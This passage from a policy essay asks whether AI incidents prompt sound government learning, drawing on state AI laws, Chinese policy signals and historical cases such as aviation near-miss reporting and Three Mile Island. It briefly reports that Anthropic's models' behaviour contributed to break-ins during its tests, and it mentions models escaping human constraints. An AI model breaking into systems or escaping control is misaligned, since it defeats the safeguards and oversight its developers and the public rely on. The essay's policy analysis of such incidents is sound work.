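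It is harder to tell whether the Illinois law was a response to an incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. It dates from July 2026, the month Anthropic disclosed the break-ins during its tests, but Illinois legislators normally pass bills by the end of May, so they had probably settled the text before that disclosure.

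After several teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide, California passed SB 243 in 2025. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for handling suicidal remarks and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Although the deaths were vivid and close to home, the legislature regulated the kind of product involved rather than treating all AI as dangerous. This counts against the prediction that such events will lead leaders to draw overly broad lessons.

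SB 53 was based on forecasts of catastrophe, so it also largely leaves out small warnings. For example, it requires a company to report that it lost control of a model only if someone died or was injured. The false tip in Philadelphia would not have met that condition.

### Washington and Beijing

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on that danger in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported.

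Two years earlier, Chinese officials meeting Americans in Switzerland had treated runaway AI as almost theoretical. The best-known incidents since then happened at American companies, so any change in their view may fit the pattern Johnson and Tierney's work suggests, that leaders learn more readily from other people's failures. Trump had the same incidents to learn from, but they involved companies whose success he treats as part of his legacy.

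But the Chinese government was preparing for AI emergencies before 2026. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The Qiushi essay also appeared in the month Xi met Trump and called for cooperation on safety, so it may have been partly diplomacy. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their most capable models for anyone to download, that would be better evidence of a change in belief, because the government would be giving up an advantage, which it doesn't do by publishing an essay.

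The two systems also differ in how much outsiders can see. In Washington, Coxon could address the public directly, senators argued over drafts, and the president's refusal was clear. Beijing can act without a public argument, but outsiders cannot see whether officials ignored earlier warnings or what finally persuaded them.

### Would a warning shot produce sound policy?

People who study AI risk call an incident a warning shot if it is serious enough to alarm governments but leaves them able to respond. Warner seems to think Congress needs one. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said in September. The Associated Press article that quotes him notes that Congress and the White House acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic.

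In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for optimism. They expect AI to spread gradually enough for societies to correct mistakes along the way, and they point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fallen behind. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about twenty feet after another car had struck her. Because California already issued permits for driverless cars, it was able to suspend Cruise's 22 days later and leave its rival Waymo on the road.

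South Korea changed its law on medical testing after a much larger emergency. An outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, partly because testing was slow. The change let the government approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 the country was testing for Covid on a large scale weeks before the United States.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much less hopeful. In a 2022 essay he observed that even Covid had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity may not survive its first serious failure with a superhuman system, and they want an international halt before such a failure occurs. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that supporters of a pause should not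 count on a disaster to persuade the public.

Cruz worries about the opposite mistake, and told the Senate it must not legislate "hastily." The response to the September 11, 2001, attacks supports both views. Airlines strengthened their cockpit doors, which directly addressed how the hijackers had taken control. But the attacks also helped the Bush administration win support for invading Iraq, which had played no part in them.

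The optimists' cases support their view only where officials already had authority or had time to acquire it before the next emergency. Such cases cannot refute Soares and Yudkowsky's claim about a first failure, which is a forecast. A weaker version of that claim, that even an accurate lesson may go out of date, is hard to dismiss because early incidents involve less capable models than later ones will. The French lesson about defense had gone out of date by 1940. The events of September 2026 also support Elmore, since one resignation put AI at the center of Senate debate but senators had no agreed bill to pass.

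### What would help leaders learn

Prompt disclosure gives others a chance to learn from a mistake before they repeat it. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport in Virginia descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people aboard died.

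In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system in which pilots and controllers can report such mistakes with some protection from punishment. It has since collected more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer, though better equipment and training account for much of the improvement. A similar system for AI would need to accept reports of minor events like the Philadelphia tip. It would also have to deny protection to anyone who conceals what happened. California suspended Cruise partly because the state said that the company had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman.

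Independent investigators help by looking past the first explanation. If the regulator had run the Three Mile Island inquiry, it would have had good reason to blame only the valve and the operators, but Kemeny's panel criticized the regulator too. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing evidence that its models' behavior, as well as a network connection, had contributed to the break-ins. But a government should not have to depend on a company to disclose such evidence, especially one preparing to sell shares to the public. Even an independent investigation does not guarantee learning. Birkland warned in 2009 that many "lessons learned" reports are "fantasy documents," which agencies produce to show that they have responded.

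Exercises are the nearest substitute for living through a crisis, but the evidence that they work is mixed. In December 2019, South Korean health officials rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China. They worked out how to identify and test for the virus, and within weeks they were doing both in a real outbreak. American officials also rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2019, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. It revealed confusion over who was in charge and a shortage of money and supplies, but the government had not fixed these problems when Covid arrived.

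Even fiction can sometimes affect a leader. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether that could really happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. This is some evidence against Cohen's view that only personal fear of war teaches leaders caution, though acting on computer security was a much smaller step for Reagan than giving up nuclear threats would have been for Khrushchev.

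The Korean exercise probably helped because it involved the people who would have to develop and run the tests. An AI exercise should likewise include whoever could order a company to stop using a dangerous model. The Senate's draft bill would have given the federal government that power over new releases, but the talks stalled before anyone introduced the bill.
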